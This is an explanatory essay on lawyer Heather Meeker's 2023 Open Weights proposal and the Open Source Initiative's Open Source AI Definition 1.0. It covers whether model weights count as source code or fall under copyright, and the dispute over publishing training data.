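# Heather Meeker on the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition

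## Open source software, AI models and Heather Meeker's work

Heather Meeker is an American lawyer who specialises in open source licensing, the legal terms under which programmers let anyone use, change and pass on their software. Since 2023 she has argued that those terms do not transfer neatly to artificial intelligence. In *Toward an Open Weights Definition* (June 2023), she called for a separate standard for weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine its output. In a 2026 Stanford Law School interview, *Why Open Source AI Is Having Its Moment*, she said that a machine learning model has no source, and that handing over all the training data is probably impossible for most of the models people want to use. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the accepted definition of open source software, released version 1.0 of its Open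 Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024. The definition requires developers to publish code and weights but lets them describe their training data instead of publishing it.

### How open source works for software

A programmer writes source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer executes. In *The importance of Open Source AI and the challenges of liberating data*, Stefano Maffulli (2023), then the OSI's executive director, calls this translation irreversible. That is true for practical purposes, since someone who has only the binary can run the program but will struggle to understand or repair it. In *source available scorecard*, Meeker (2018) writes that commercial vendors in the 1990s tended to deliver only binaries, with an escrow arrangement that released the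 source code if, say, the vendor went bankrupt.

A software licence gets its force from copyright. Copyright law gives the author the exclusive right to copy, modify and distribute a program, so anyone else needs permission, which the licence grants on certain conditions. Meeker explains the mechanism through version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), a widely used free software licence. Recipients don't have to accept the GPL, but nothing else permits them to modify or distribute the program. Anyone who does so has therefore either accepted the conditions, even without signing or clicking anything, or infringed the copyright.

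A US statute lets the owner of a copy of a program make any further copy the computer needs to run it. Vendors who want to restrict mere use have therefore had to get users to agree to a contract, usually through a click-to-accept screen. Meeker adds that the statutory exception covers a single machine, so a company that deploys a program across thousands of cloud servers makes thousands of copies and needs a licence for them.

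All of this assumes that copyright covers the thing licensed. Maffulli wanted AI models kept out of copyright altogether. If the law did that, a licence on model weights would bind only people who had agreed to it as a contract. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* warns that contracts can impose a much wider range of restrictions than copyright licences can.

The GNU Project, which began the free software movement, sets out four freedoms that a licence must give every user: to run the program for any purpose (freedom 0), to study how it works and change it (freedom 1), to redistribute copies (freedom 2), and to distribute modified versions (freedom 3). Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to source code. A permissive licence lets recipients pass on modified versions under almost any terms, while a copyleft licence such as the GPL requires them to use the same terms.

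The OSI judges licences by the ten criteria in *The Open Source Definition* (2006) (OSD), which it adapted from the guidelines of the Debian operating system project. Most of the criteria concern the wording of the licence. For example, a licence must allow free redistribution without a royalty and allow derived works, and its rights must apply to every later recipient without a further agreement.

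Criterion 2 requires that the program include source code or that the developer offer it for no more than a reasonable cost of reproduction. The source code must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify ...", which excludes deliberately obfuscated code and the intermediate output of a preprocessor or translator. The OSI explains in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) that programs evolve through modification, so modification has to be easy. The criterion thus defines source code by its function. The GNU Project does the same in more general terms, saying that whatever form a developer changes is the source code of that developer's version.

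Criterion 5 forbids licences from discriminating against persons or groups, and criterion 6 forbids them from restricting the program's use in any field of endeavour, with business and genetic research given as examples. According to the annotated text, the main aim of criterion 6 was to stop licences from excluding commercial users, but it also rules out every other field-of-use restriction, including a ban on military use that many programmers might welcome. Meeker reads criteria 5, 6, 8 and 10 together as the OSI's less pithy version of "Freedom Zero". She writes that engineers and businesspeople often ask her for an open source licence that permits only non-commercial use, and she has to tell them that none exists.

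### What an AI developer can release

A language model has four main parts that its developer can publish or keep back, and they come into being in different ways.

- Engineers write the training code. It feeds text to the network, measures how far the network's prediction of the next word was off, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, over and over.
- Developers gather the training data, mostly from documents that other people wrote for other purposes, and then filter and format it. The quantities are large: the Pile, a dataset that the research group EleutherAI used, takes up 825 gibibytes, against 43 for the whole of Wikipedia. Meta trained the largest model in its first LLaMA family on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words.
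- Nobody writes the weights. A computer produces them by running the training code on the data, and in that LLaMA model there are 65 billion.
- Engineers also write the inference code, which loads the finished weights and computes an answer to a user's input.

Few developers publish all four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a downloadable model need not be open source, and gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which come with inference code but not training code. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) has a more detailed list of 17 components, including the code for preparing data, the evaluation results and the documentation. It also argues that open source licences suit a model's architecture, which engineers express in code, but that open-data licences suit the weights better because weights are data. This distinction bears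 on Meeker's case for a separate standard.

It is not obvious which of these parts is the source code, because developers need different parts for different changes. Suppose a company publishes a general language model, and a developer wants it to answer questions about Portuguese tax law. She can fine-tune it by collecting two thousand worked answers, running a short round of further training on them and saving the altered weights. She doesn't need to see the original training data. Another developer learns that the original data contained stolen medical records, and he wants a model that never learned from them. He can't start from the published weights, because the records have already shaped them. He has to delete the records from the dataset and run the training code again from the beginning.

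The GNU Project defines source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes to it. By that rule, a model's source code is the weights for someone fine-tuning it, but the dataset and training code for someone retraining it. In ordinary software, a programmer opens the same files whether correcting one line or rewriting half the program.

Fine-tuning is the more common practice. When the OSI surveyed models on the sharing platform Hugging Face for *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), it found that most build on existing models and that few developers start from scratch. This is some evidence that developers prefer to modify weights, but it is limited because many of them could not have obtained the original data or paid for a full training run. Programmers without source code can also patch a binary, but that does not make the binary source code. Weights also resemble a binary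 in the way most relevant to criterion 2, since a machine generated them and a person cannot read them.

People can read and edit the training data, but it does not determine the model by itself. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, writes that the model also depends on the code, settings such as the learning rate, the random numbers drawn during training, the versions of the supporting software, and even the type of graphics chip. Changing any one of these may change the weights. Hatta argues that copyleft always rested on the technical premise that anyone could rebuild the binary from the published source by a known procedure. That premise fails for models. Even a developer who released all 17 of White and colleagues' components could not guarantee that someone else would get identical weights. Many datasets also contain personal information or copyrighted text that the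 developer may not legally republish.

Inference code and training code are both source code in the full traditional sense, but neither contains what makes one model different from another. The same inference code can run many sets of weights, and training code can't produce a model without data.

### Meeker's practice and interests

Meeker worked as a programmer before she became a lawyer in Silicon Valley. In *Interview with Heather Meeker* (Rometsch, 2021), she said that clients began asking her in the mid-1990s whether they could use free programs under licences that almost no lawyer understood. Most lawyers said no, but she decided the right answer was "Yes, but" and began working out the conditions. Her book *Open Source for Business*, a handbook for lawyers, engineers and businesspeople, is now in its fourth edition. She also served on the core drafting team for version 2.0 of the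 Mozilla Public License, an open source licence.

Much of her other drafting has been of licence terms that do not meet the OSI's definition of open source. From about 2018, several companies that gave their software away began to worry that cloud providers such as Amazon could sell it as an online service without owing them anything. No open source licence could prevent this. Some of the companies, many of them Meeker's clients, moved part of their code to "source-available" licences, which let users read the code but forbid certain uses, typically offering a competing service. Meeker coordinated the drafting of the Commons Clause, a restriction that developers can add to an ordinary open source licence. Redis Labs and Neo4j, among others, adopted it. She was also the primary drafter of the Elastic License 2.0 and helped draft the PolyForm licences, a set of standard licences with limits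 such as non-commercial use.

She has never presented these as open source. In her 2018 article, she asks in a heading whether they are and answers with a flat no, and she told Rometsch that the thing to avoid is calling something open source when it is not. But she is also impatient with the OSD in that article, saying that it had gone more than twenty years without an update, that cloud computing had made it hard to interpret, and that it was turning into a "holy text". She wants the label kept accurate but does not assume that the existing text can settle every new case, and both attitudes help explain her later position on AI.

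She also had a financial stake in the subject. In 2023 she was both a general partner at OSS Capital, a venture capital fund that invests in young companies built on open source software, and a partner at the law firm Tech Law Partners, according to her biography at PLI, a legal training provider. Joseph Jacks founded the fund. Meeker wrote in June 2023 that OSS Capital had committed to sponsor the OSI's work on a definition for AI, and in September the Open Source Initiative (2023) named it the Platinum sponsor of its "Defining Open Source AI" event, which Google, GitHub and Amazon also supported. So OSS Capital was helping to pay for the OSI's definition while Meeker and Jacks promoted their own draft. Her interests do not favor one particular definition, because an investor in open source companies gains both from a label that customers trust and from one that is easy to earn.

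Meeker now holds posts at Tech Law Partners and at Chinstrap Community, which she co-founded as a resource centre for founders and investors in commercial open source. Her current Stanford Law School biography, *Heather Meeker*, no longer lists OSS Capital.

### Why the OSI began its process in 2023

The OSI had started researching AI in July 2022, and its top objective was to determine what criterion 2 means for AI. Early in 2023 it proposed a slow public drafting process to partner organisations, modelled on the one that produced version 3 of the GPL. Drafting would run through 2024 and finish in 2025. According to the OSI, the partners thought this was far too long. Every week raised the risk that "Open Source AI" would become a generic phrase and that European regulators would write their own definition. The board set a deadline of October 2024.

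The fear about regulators was based on a draft of the European Union's AI Act. Maffulli (2023) wrote in *Now is the time to define Open Source AI* that the draft made exceptions for "Open Source AI" and that nobody knew what the words covered. He also complained that developers kept announcing models as "open" or "Open Source" under terms that each added some restriction.

Meta's releases became the best-known case. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), dated 24 February, Meta offered the first LLaMA models under a non-commercial research licence, with access granted case by case, and presented this as a commitment to open science. On 18 July Meta (2023) went further, calling Llama 2 the next generation of its "open source large language model". The OSI had already held its first drafting meeting on 21 June, so Llama 2 cannot have prompted the process, though it gave the OSI its clearest example.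 The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) reported that the Llama 2 licence forbade using the model to train other language models and required a special licence for any product with more than 700 million monthly users.

The OSI answered in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* that these terms failed criteria 5 and 6, because they limited commercial use for some users and ruled out certain purposes for everyone. It defended the rule by arguing that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for, citing the use of Linux in medical devices and rockets. The OSI could reject Meta's licence without a new definition, but it added the reservation "even assuming the term can be validly applied" to a large language model. That doubt would have remained if Meta had dropped every restriction. A developer who releases weights under a fully permissive licence but keeps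 the training data secret satisfies criteria 5 and 6. Whether that developer has released any source code depends on criterion 2, which had no agreed interpretation for AI in 2023.

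## 2023: Meeker's Open Weights proposal and the OSI's first meeting

Meeker published her own proposal on 8 June 2023, two weeks before the OSI's first drafting meeting. She announced that OSS Capital was starting a project to collect comments on a definition of Open Weights, and that a first draft was on GitHub. Joseph Jacks had recently posted about the idea, and she reported significant interest in it. She did not want to wait because developers and users urgently needed a definition to choose between models. She hoped that the project and the OSI's work would fit together, and wrote that the exact substance mattered less than having a definition everyone could trust.

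### The argument for a separate standard

The post mostly states conclusions. The reasoning is in the project's README, the introductory page of its GitHub repository. OSS Capital published an early version, *Open Weights*, in June 2023 without naming an individual author.

The argument starts from the fact that anyone with programming skills can read a program's source code, find its faults and improve it. The open source movement grew up around that possibility. Weights are large matrices of numbers rather than lines of code, so someone who opens the file can't tell what a given number means or trace a wrong answer to a faulty line. OSS Capital then applied the four freedoms to weights. People can run weights and pass them on, but studying and modifying them is "non-trivial, or functionally impossible". OSS Capital concluded that the principles of open source software do not apply directly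 to weights, which need their own framework, as close to the four freedoms as possible.

If people can't study or modify a model using the weights alone, one could instead demand that the developer release more, such as the training code and data. The README keeps the weights as the licensed material and adapts the freedoms to fit them. In 2025, Sam Johnston's Open Source Alliance took a position between these two with its similarly named draft, OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, which acknowledges that studying and modifying may be limited without the training data and reserves the term "open weight" for that case.

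Meeker's post left out privacy, human rights and getting permission from the people who own the training material. She wrote that these issues would take time to work out, and that she and her colleagues wanted to preserve the original idea of openness, meaning Freedom Zero and the rule against discrimination. She said other people could write ethical licences or go to legislators.

Leaving out clearance creates a risk for anyone who uses the weights, because a developer can only license rights that it holds. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US Copyright Act does not settle whether weights are a copy of the works a model learned from. If a court decided that a model contained a copy of a novel, the novelist could object to a company redistributing the weights, whatever licence the developer had attached.

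Clearance is also separate from disclosure, since a developer could list every book in a dataset without having permission to use any of them. Meeker set clearance aside but kept disclosure within the project. She wrote that a definition had to cover the licensed material as well as the licence, including what the licensor must disclose to make that material open, and she called this "the most difficult challenge". For software, the OSD requires the source code. The post, the README and the project's licence don't list the required disclosures for a model, so they don't show whether or how the draft definition handled the problem.

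### The licence

The project also produced a model licence, the *Open Weights Permissive License Version 1.0.0*. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licences, preserves the text, which has four short clauses.

- **Scope.** The licence covers neural networks and other machine learning models, along with any software, data or other material that the licensor designates. A developer could therefore put a whole training set under it, but nothing requires this. A developer who designates only the weights has complied.
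- **Grant.** Recipients may do everything that would otherwise infringe the licensor's intellectual property rights, including copyright, patents and trade secrets. Trademarks and publicity rights stay with their owner. There is no restriction on commercial use or on any field of use, so the text is faithful to Freedom Zero.
- **Notices.** Someone who modifies the material may distribute the result under any terms. Anyone who passes on the licensed elements in a way that depends on the grant must tell recipients that those elements are available under the licence, by supplying a copy or a reference. Where the web address for that reference should be, the text has the placeholder "[URL TBD]".
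- **No liability.** The material comes as is, without warranty, as far as the law allows. The clause then declares that "the license" will not be liable for damages, where it presumably means the licensor.

The placeholder and the slip in the last clause suggest an unfinished draft, despite the version number. The scope is also odd, because OSS Capital based the project on the argument that weights were too unlike software to follow the same rules, then produced a licence that covers both. The two positions are compatible if the difficulty is in deciding what a developer must release, rather than what permissions to attach to it.

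The later README, Open-Weights' *Open Weights*, says there will be no copyleft version because such licences "cannot translate well" to neural net weights, but does not explain further. It also drops the early version's warning that governments might ban AI because they saw it as a threat to their power. It says the definition may need another look if a consensus on regulation emerges, and that licensing terms are a poor way to deal with privacy, human rights and data clearance.

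The later README also omits the promise to sponsor the OSI and the praise for other communities working on definitions. These omissions are weak evidence of a falling-out. The revision removed every "we" and every mention of OSS Capital, so the sponsorship line may have been cut only because the text was no longer written on behalf of a company. OSS Capital was still the OSI's Platinum sponsor in September 2023.

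### Can people modify weights?

The README's claim about modification was too strong even in June 2023. Three months earlier, Stanford researchers had made the model Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA weights further on answers from an OpenAI model. This changed the weights and produced a model that followed instructions far better than the original. Such fine-tuning is now an ordinary commercial practice. The law firm Cooley tells businesses in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) that open-weight licences typically permit modification. The Open Source Initiative does not accept weights alone as open source AI, but it agrees that they let others fine-tune and adapt a model.

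The claim is easier to defend if "modify" means finding the passage responsible for some behaviour and rewriting it, as a programmer does with source code. A developer who fine-tunes a model chooses the training examples but does not decide which weights change, and she may alter other behaviour by accident.

How much this matters depends on the change someone wants to make. A commenter on *Open Source AI isn't Open Source*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that weights are unlike a compiled binary because most modifications people want are possible, and easiest, with the weights alone. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that users can run open-weight models or train them further but cannot fully customise them. Both can be right, because the commenter has small adjustments in mind and Marcus is comparing weights with a program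 in which a user can change anything.

So people who have only a model's weights keep some freedom to modify it, but of the four freedoms, the freedom to study is the most limited. This weakens the README's argument but does not refute it. A standard for weights would still have to define what counts as enough material for study, which criterion 2 of the OSD does not clearly do.

### Does copyright cover weights?

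Weights also differ from software legally, which the README does not mention. Open source licences rest on copyright, and many lawyers doubt that copyright covers weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that there is no settled precedent but describes protection as unlikely, because copyright requires a human author.

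Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a post on the legal publisher's blog, discusses three obstacles to copyright protection for weights from a European standpoint. The first is that weights are numerical values, not text in a programming language. This is the weakest, as the post acknowledges, because compiled programs are also numbers that people can't read, and US courts have protected compiled code since the early 1980s. The second is that no programmer controls the values. A compiler translates code that a person wrote, but weights aren't translated from any such code. One could reply that engineers control the training process at a high level, but it is debatable whether that amounts to authorship. The third, which the post describes as the hardest to overcome, is that each weight is purely functional, and EU law denies protection where technical function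 dictates the expression.

If these doubts are justified, the README's emphasis on readability is misplaced as a matter of copyright, because an unreadable file can still have an author. The stronger legal reason for treating weights separately is that they may have no author.

Meeker's 2023 texts do not work out what would follow for her licence if copyright does not cover weights, but its wording allows some inferences. A recipient of permissively licensed weights would lose almost nothing, because she could copy, alter and sell them without permission. The licensor could no longer enforce the notice requirement. In the OSI's forum, a lawyer commenting on draft 0.0.7 of the definition reaches the same conclusion about attribution and says the warranty disclaimer would also become unenforceable. The licence grant would still be of some use as a promise not to assert patents. It would matter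 less for trade secrets, since publishing the weights ends their secrecy.

A copyleft licence would lose much more of its force. Suppose a developer releases weights on condition that anyone who distributes a modified version uses the same terms, and a company fine-tunes them and sells the result under a closed licence. With software, the developer could sue for copyright infringement. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the company doesn't need the licence and can ignore its condition. A contract would bind only the recipients who had agreed to it.

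European law might supply a substitute. The EU gives database makers a separate 15-year right to stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of a database, and the Wolters Kluwer post argues that weights could qualify. Licence conditions would then have some force beyond contract, even against a person who fine-tunes the model. But the right belongs only to companies and individuals based in the EU, and it protects investment in collecting existing material, not in creating new material. It is unclear whether training counts as collecting or creating.

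All this is a good reason to refuse to write a copyleft version, but nothing in the README shows that it was OSS Capital's reason. Another possible reason is that software copyleft obliges people to pass on source code, and the project had not identified an equivalent for models. The second release candidate of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* leaves the legal question open. It requires no specific legal mechanism for freeing the weights, and it allows terms that make modified versions carry the original conditions.

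Lawyers have since returned to the idea of a permissive licence for models. In August 2026 Michael Dolan asked the OSI to approve the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 (*For Approval*, 2026), arguing that existing licences were written mainly for software and might not expressly grant every right that applies to a model. Like the 2023 licence, OpenMDW-1.1 covers models, software and data together and has no copyleft condition. It is more complete, since it names database rights, leaves outputs unrestricted and tells recipients that they are responsible for clearing other people's rights. It also ends the licence of anyone who sues over patents or copyright in the materials, except in response to a suit. Nvidia uses it for 19 models.

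Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget for *A legal minefield* (2026) that permissive software licences are fairly straightforward to apply to models, and that he knew of no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to a standard licence such as Apache 2.0. In the same article, Dolan described a weights file as basically data, which leaves people unsure what a copyright licence allows them to do with it. In practice, most developers have sided with Fontana. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 307 of the top 500 models carry permissive licences, and that 286 of those use Apache 2.0 or MIT, both written for software. This shows that developers did not have to wait for a special licence, but not that software licences are legally sound for weights. Few people have a reason to test that in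 court when the licence is permissive.

### The first OSI meeting

On 21 June 2023, the OSI gathered a small group for four hours at Mozilla's headquarters in San Francisco. Its recap, *Towards a definition of “Open Artificial Intelligence”* (2023), lists eight participants, including Meeker and fellow lawyers Luis Villa and Lila Bailey, and states that they were not representing their employers. Maffulli and three OSI board members joined the discussion.

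The participants generally agreed that the OSD did not cover AI. Most also thought that a new definition should not restrict what people use a system for. One said that a ban on medical uses of the image generator Stable Diffusion kept researchers from helping paralysed patients. Several sympathised with the aims of ethical restrictions, but the consensus was that licences were the wrong way to enforce them. Few supported requiring attribution for training data, and someone pointed out that the credits for one dataset might run to 300 million pages.

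The Open Source Initiative described the group as "soundly divided" on the transparency of training data. One participant objected that nobody outside a company knows what has shaped its private models, and said this harms society. Another worried that models will be biased if people withhold their medical or financial records from training. The group also distinguished data that developers might disclose, such as postcodes, from data they should not, such as a single patient's tumour scans.

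None of these remarks is attributed to a named person, so none is evidence of what Meeker said. In her post of 8 June, she called for separate treatment of weights and rejected limits on use, both consistent with the majority view. Neither the recap nor the post shows whether she took a side on data transparency.

### Licence categories and Meeker's later statements

Six days after the meeting, Sid Sijbrandij, a co-founder of the software company GitLab, published a scheme for naming AI licences in *AI weights are not open "source"* (2023). He had made it "with Heather Meeker's input". He credited Meeker and Jacks with the Open Weights definition and proposed five categories, which people could apply separately to a model's code, weights and data.

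| Category | What recipients may do | Example or model |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing without explicit permission | Fully closed licences |
| Collaborator | Non-commercial use, for approved recipients under a non-disclosure agreement | Meta's first LLaMA weights |
| Available | Non-commercial use, for anyone | Creative Commons non-commercial licences |
| Ethical | Commercial use, but not for certain purposes or behaviour | The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) |
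| Open | Use for any purpose | Licences that meet the OSI's criteria |

The scheme extends to AI the distinction Meeker already drew between source-available and open source software, but it does not settle what a developer must disclose. Sijbrandij reserves the word "open" for licences that meet all ten OSD criteria. Criterion 2 requires source code, and he insists that weights are not source code, so they can pass only if someone waives or reinterprets that criterion. The categories depend on what recipients may do with each part they receive, so a developer who keeps the dataset secret can still offer "Open Weights". It is unknown how much of this came from Meeker, who did not sign the article.

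Meeker did sign an essay for the OSI's website ahead of a webinar series that began on 26 September. The OSI labelled it "Sponsor opinion". In *To trust AI, it must be open and transparent. Period*, she asks what open source AI is and answers that nobody knows yet. She explains that people write software, whereas models learn from data that people provide. A programmer needs source code to fix a program, but needs training software, training data and a training plan to fix a model. Even then, reproducing the model exactly ranges from difficult to nearly impossible.

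Meeker puts more weight on data in the essay than in the June texts. She names transparency as the one overarching quality of anything open source, and gives the example of an AI system that screens job applicants or helps decide a prison sentence. She writes that nobody can tell from an output why the model produced it, so the only way to see whether the training was correct is to look at the inputs. Someone who has only the weights can't do that, so a model could come with every permission in the Open Weights licence and still lack the transparency she was asking for in September. The two positions are compatible if open weights and open source AI are separate standards, one more demanding than the other, but she did not put it that way in 2023. She said she hoped people would "figure out how to guarantee transparency", but did not write that developers must publish their data.

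At least one other person from the June meeting was rethinking criterion 2. In his 9 October talk, *Why Open Source AI matters*, the OSI board member Justin Colannino (2023) asked whether the preferred form for modification was still the right focus, and set out autonomy, transparency and collaborative improvement as the goals a definition should serve.

Meeker made her case to a general audience that year in a talk at the TEDAI conference in San Francisco, "Why we need open-source AI". According to TED, she addressed AI companies' inconsistent and confusing use of open source branding, explained how AI differs from conventional software, and stressed developing AI collaboratively. Irene Liu, introducing her in the 2026 Stanford Law School interview, described the talk as a case for openness, transparency and public trust. Neither description includes her view on whether a developer must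 publish training data.

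## 2024: the training-data dispute and version 1.0

Participants at the June 2023 meeting disagreed over training data, and the question dominated the OSI's drafting until the definition's release. According to the OSI's record of the process, the board had set two conditions besides the October 2024 deadline. The definition needed support from AI developers, users and people affected by AI decisions, and some existing systems had to meet it.

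### How the OSI drafted the definition

In autumn 2023 the OSI hired Do Big Good, a firm that specialises in co-design, in which the people affected by a decision help to make it. Participants at workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa reworded the four freedoms for AI, and version 1.0 keeps their text. More than 50 volunteers joined the process.

In February 2024, four online groups each examined one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and the computer vision library OpenCV. Working from an early version of White and colleagues' Model Openness Framework, their members voted on which components someone needs to use, study, modify and share the system. Based on the votes, the OSI graded training code, inference code and weights as "required", data preparation code as "likely required", and training datasets as "maybe required". It set the cutoff for required components just above "maybe",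 a choice it later described as arbitrary. It wanted to test whether a definition that did not require the dataset would still exclude models like Llama. The results went into draft 0.0.6 on 10 March.

The vote was also disputed. Members of the Llama 2 group, two of whom worked at Meta, could vote −1 against a component, but the other groups could not. The OSI says this came to light only in September, and that the results were the same after it removed the negative votes. Sam Johnston disagrees in *The Missing Third Leg*, an essay he shared on the OSI's forum before the first release candidate. He says that removing those votes made training data a requirement. A recount alone could not settle whether it was required, because that also depended on the OSI's cutoff for requiring a component. Johnston also says the OSI told a public meeting that it had never intended the vote to be representative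 or democratic.

Draft 0.0.8, which the Open Source Initiative published in late April, made the original dataset optional and required "data information" instead. Volunteers then tested the drafts on 13 AI systems, but most could not finish because they could not find the documentation they needed. By August the main structure was in place, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) judged draft 0.0.9 "pretty solid". The first release candidate required "a detailed description" of the training data. The second required "the complete description", along with code showing how the developer filtered the data. Developers still did not have to publish the data itself. On 10 and 11 October, 18 experts met in Paris to discuss how to design, license and regulate training datasets, but their recommendations went into a separate white paper.

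Meeker is not among the named working-group members, reviewers or Open Source Initiative endorsers, and there is no known statement by her from 2024 about the drafts or the release.

### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative (2024) released version 1.0 on 28 October at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh. The definition has three requirements, which together make up what the Initiative calls the preferred form for modifying a machine learning system.

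- **Data information.** The developer must describe the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This includes a complete description of all the data, covering where it came from, how the developer selected and labelled it, and how the developer processed and filtered it. The developer must also list all publicly available data and all data obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and say where to get it.
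- **Code.** The developer must release the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under licences that the OSI has approved.
- **Parameters.** The developer must release the weights and other settings under "OSI-approved terms". Intermediate versions saved during training are an example of what this might include.

The same requirements apply to "Open Source weights", which must come with the data information and the code that produced them. A developer who releases only weights therefore cannot use that name, however permissive the licence. Version 1.0 has no separate standard for weights, which Meeker's 2023 project had tried to create.

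The definition does not specify how close a rebuilt system must be to count as substantially equivalent. Draft 0.0.8 referred to recreating the system with "the same or similar data", but version 1.0 omits that phrase.

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data into four classes. Open data is data that anyone may copy, modify and pass on. Public data is data that others can inspect, though it may later disappear. Obtainable data is available from someone else, perhaps for a price. Unshareable data is data that the developer cannot release, for an explainable reason such as medical privacy. The developer must describe this data well enough that, for example, a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

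The FAQ also says that open data "must be shared", but the definition only requires the developer to describe the data and list where to obtain it. Johnston had argued on the forum before the release that an FAQ only informs readers and should not be relied on as part of the standard. If he is right, a developer can satisfy version 1.0 without supplying any training documents. The definition also lacks a test for "unshareable". If a company owns a private archive that it could lawfully publish but prefers not to, the archive fits none of the four classes neatly.

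### An invented example

Suppose a company trains a model to draft hospital discharge letters. Of the training data, 60% is public web text, 25% is medical textbooks bought from a publisher, and 15% is patient records from one hospital. A sixth of the web text, or 10% of the whole dataset, is under an open licence that lets anyone republish it. The table compares version 1.0 with a stricter rule, which has the same code and weights requirements but also requires all the data, and with a licence that covers only the weights.

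| Component | Version 1.0 | All data published | Weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (60%) | A description and a list of where to find it; under the FAQ, also a copy of the openly licensed part | A full copy | Nothing |
| Textbooks (25%) | A description, a list of titles and where to buy them | A full copy, with the publisher's permission | Nothing |
| Patient records (15%) | A description of their contents, selection, labelling and filtering | A full copy, which privacy law would probably forbid | Nothing |
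| Code | All code for data processing, training and running the model | The same | Nothing |
| Weights | Released under OSI-approved terms | The same | Released under the chosen licence |

A second hospital could use the version 1.0 release to build its own model. It would collect the web pages that are still online, buy the textbooks, substitute its own patients' records and run the published code. This would take a lot of computing power, and the resulting model would be similar but not identical.

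Under the stricter rule, the company probably could not release this model as open source. It could train a different model on the 10% of its data that it is allowed to republish, but that data includes no patient records.

With only the weights, the second hospital could run and fine-tune the model. It could not learn whether the records came only from adults, which matters if it wants to use the model on a children's ward. The Open Source Initiative says that weights reveal only a fraction of what full accountability requires. The hospital could learn from a version 1.0 release whether the records came only from adults, but outsiders would have to trust the company's description. Data information is therefore useful but incomplete by the standard Meeker set in September 2023, when she wrote that people must look at the inputs to see whether training was correct.

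### Is training data the source code?

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is a neural network's source code because the data is how the model gets programmed. He therefore thinks a definition that lets developers keep that data secret makes no sense.

The OSI rejects the analogy. In its FAQ, it explains that people write the Linux kernel line by line and can reliably rebuild it, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training and even its creators struggle to repeat the process. The data helps people study a model, but it is not necessarily what practitioners use to modify one. Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, made a related point in his endorsement of the definition, welcoming the requirement to release all the data-processing code, which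 he called the primary driver of model quality.

However, if developers prefer to modify the weights, it is unclear why the OSI includes a description of the data in the preferred form, since nobody changes a model by editing a description. The FAQ even lists all legally shareable training data as part of the preferred form. Data information makes more sense as a way to protect the freedom to study a model and rebuild it.

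In a forum thread that Stefano Maffulli started, a long-standing Debian contributor argued that a work can have several preferred forms, and that a model's weights may be one of them. He suggested that much of the disagreement came from people ranking the four freedoms differently. He put use and modification first because he could not afford to retrain even a fairly small model, and he would have relaxed the data requirement further. His view of modifying weights was much more optimistic than the one in the 2023 Open Weights README.

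He also described a test that Debian uses, which is whether the original author has something useful that everyone else lacks. By that test, the company in the invented example is withholding source material, because it can retrain on the patient records and its rivals can't, but a developer who never had a central dataset is not withholding one.

Johnston's example was Whisper, the OpenAI speech recognition model he used to transcribe 18 of the OSI's public meetings. OpenAI had released the code and weights under the MIT licence but almost none of the training data. Johnston could use and share the model, but he found that he could not properly study it or modify it beyond limited fine-tuning. He called Whisper exactly the kind of system the OSI wanted to certify. That seems wrong under version 1.0, which requires the code for collecting and preparing the data. By Johnston's own account,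 that code was also missing. Whisper better supports the view, which the OSI shares, that releasing weights does not make a model open source.

An academic replying to Johnston on the forum raised a problem that does apply to version 1.0. Suppose a researcher changes the training code, trains on similar data and gets a better model. Without the original data, even with a detailed description of it, she can't tell whether the new code or the different data caused the improvement. The OSI replies that the original OSD doesn't require reproducibility for software either, though it makes reproducibility possible. But a programmer who has the source code can change one line and keep everything else the same, which the researcher can't do without the data.

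### Data that developers may not republish

The OSI also argues, more practically, that requiring all the data would be unworkable. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* gives the example of the Pile, the dataset behind the Pythia models, which went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. Sharing the Pile appears to be legal in Japan, but its status in the European Union is unclear. The OSI asks whether a model trained on such a dataset would be open source only in Japan, and whether it would stop being open source if the dataset disappeared. It also mentions federated learning, in which a model learns from data held in many places without anyone collecting it into one dataset.

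*On the current definition of open-source AI*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, describes similar trouble with Dolma, an open dataset from the research institute Ai2. Only some of Dolma is free of copyright and privacy questions. Developers who publish their data also make themselves easier to sue. The OSI suspects that closed companies trained on much the same material, but that is harder to prove.

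Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament and director of developer policy at GitHub, sets out the legal argument in more detail in *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. Open source programmers normally hold the rights to the code they publish, but AI developers rarely hold the rights to their training text. EU copyright exceptions let people copy protected works for text and data mining, including AI training, but do not let them put those works online for others.

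A developer may train on articles from a news site that reserves all its rights but has not opted out of data mining. She may not republish the articles, but she can publish a record of which pages she copied, when, and how she processed them. Another developer can then collect the same pages under the same data-mining exception, and neither breaks copyright law.

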